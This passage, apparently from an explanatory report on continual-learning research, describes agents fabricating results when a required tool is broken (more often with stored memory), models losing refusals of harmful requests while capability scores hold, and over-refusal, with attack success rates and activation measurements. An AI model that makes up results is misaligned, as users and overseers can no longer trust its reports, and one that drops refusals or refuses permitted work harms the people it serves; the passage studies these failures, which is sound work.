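The group also tested how memory affects honesty. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool and counted how often the agents made up a result. When the agents had stored plans from earlier tasks, the rate rose from 63 to 73 percent for Qwen3-Coder and from 60 to 70 percent for GPT-4.1, a difference of three tasks for each model.

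### Why other scores give no warning

Tests of general ability contain few harmful requests, so a model can stop refusing such requests while its scores hold steady or improve. The Absolute Zero models gained 10 to 24 points in maths as their safety declined. In the three-task experiments, Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training, but its attack success rate ranged from 1.0 to 69.6 percent. A developer who carefully tracks forgetting of knowledge and skills could still miss both lost refusals and over-refusal.

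Measuring changes inside the model doesn't solve the problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's internal activations that best separates harmful from harmless requests. They compared it with the original direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The similarity was 0.74 in the least safe model, which was trained with no remedy, and 0.72 in the safest, which was trained on supplied safe answers.
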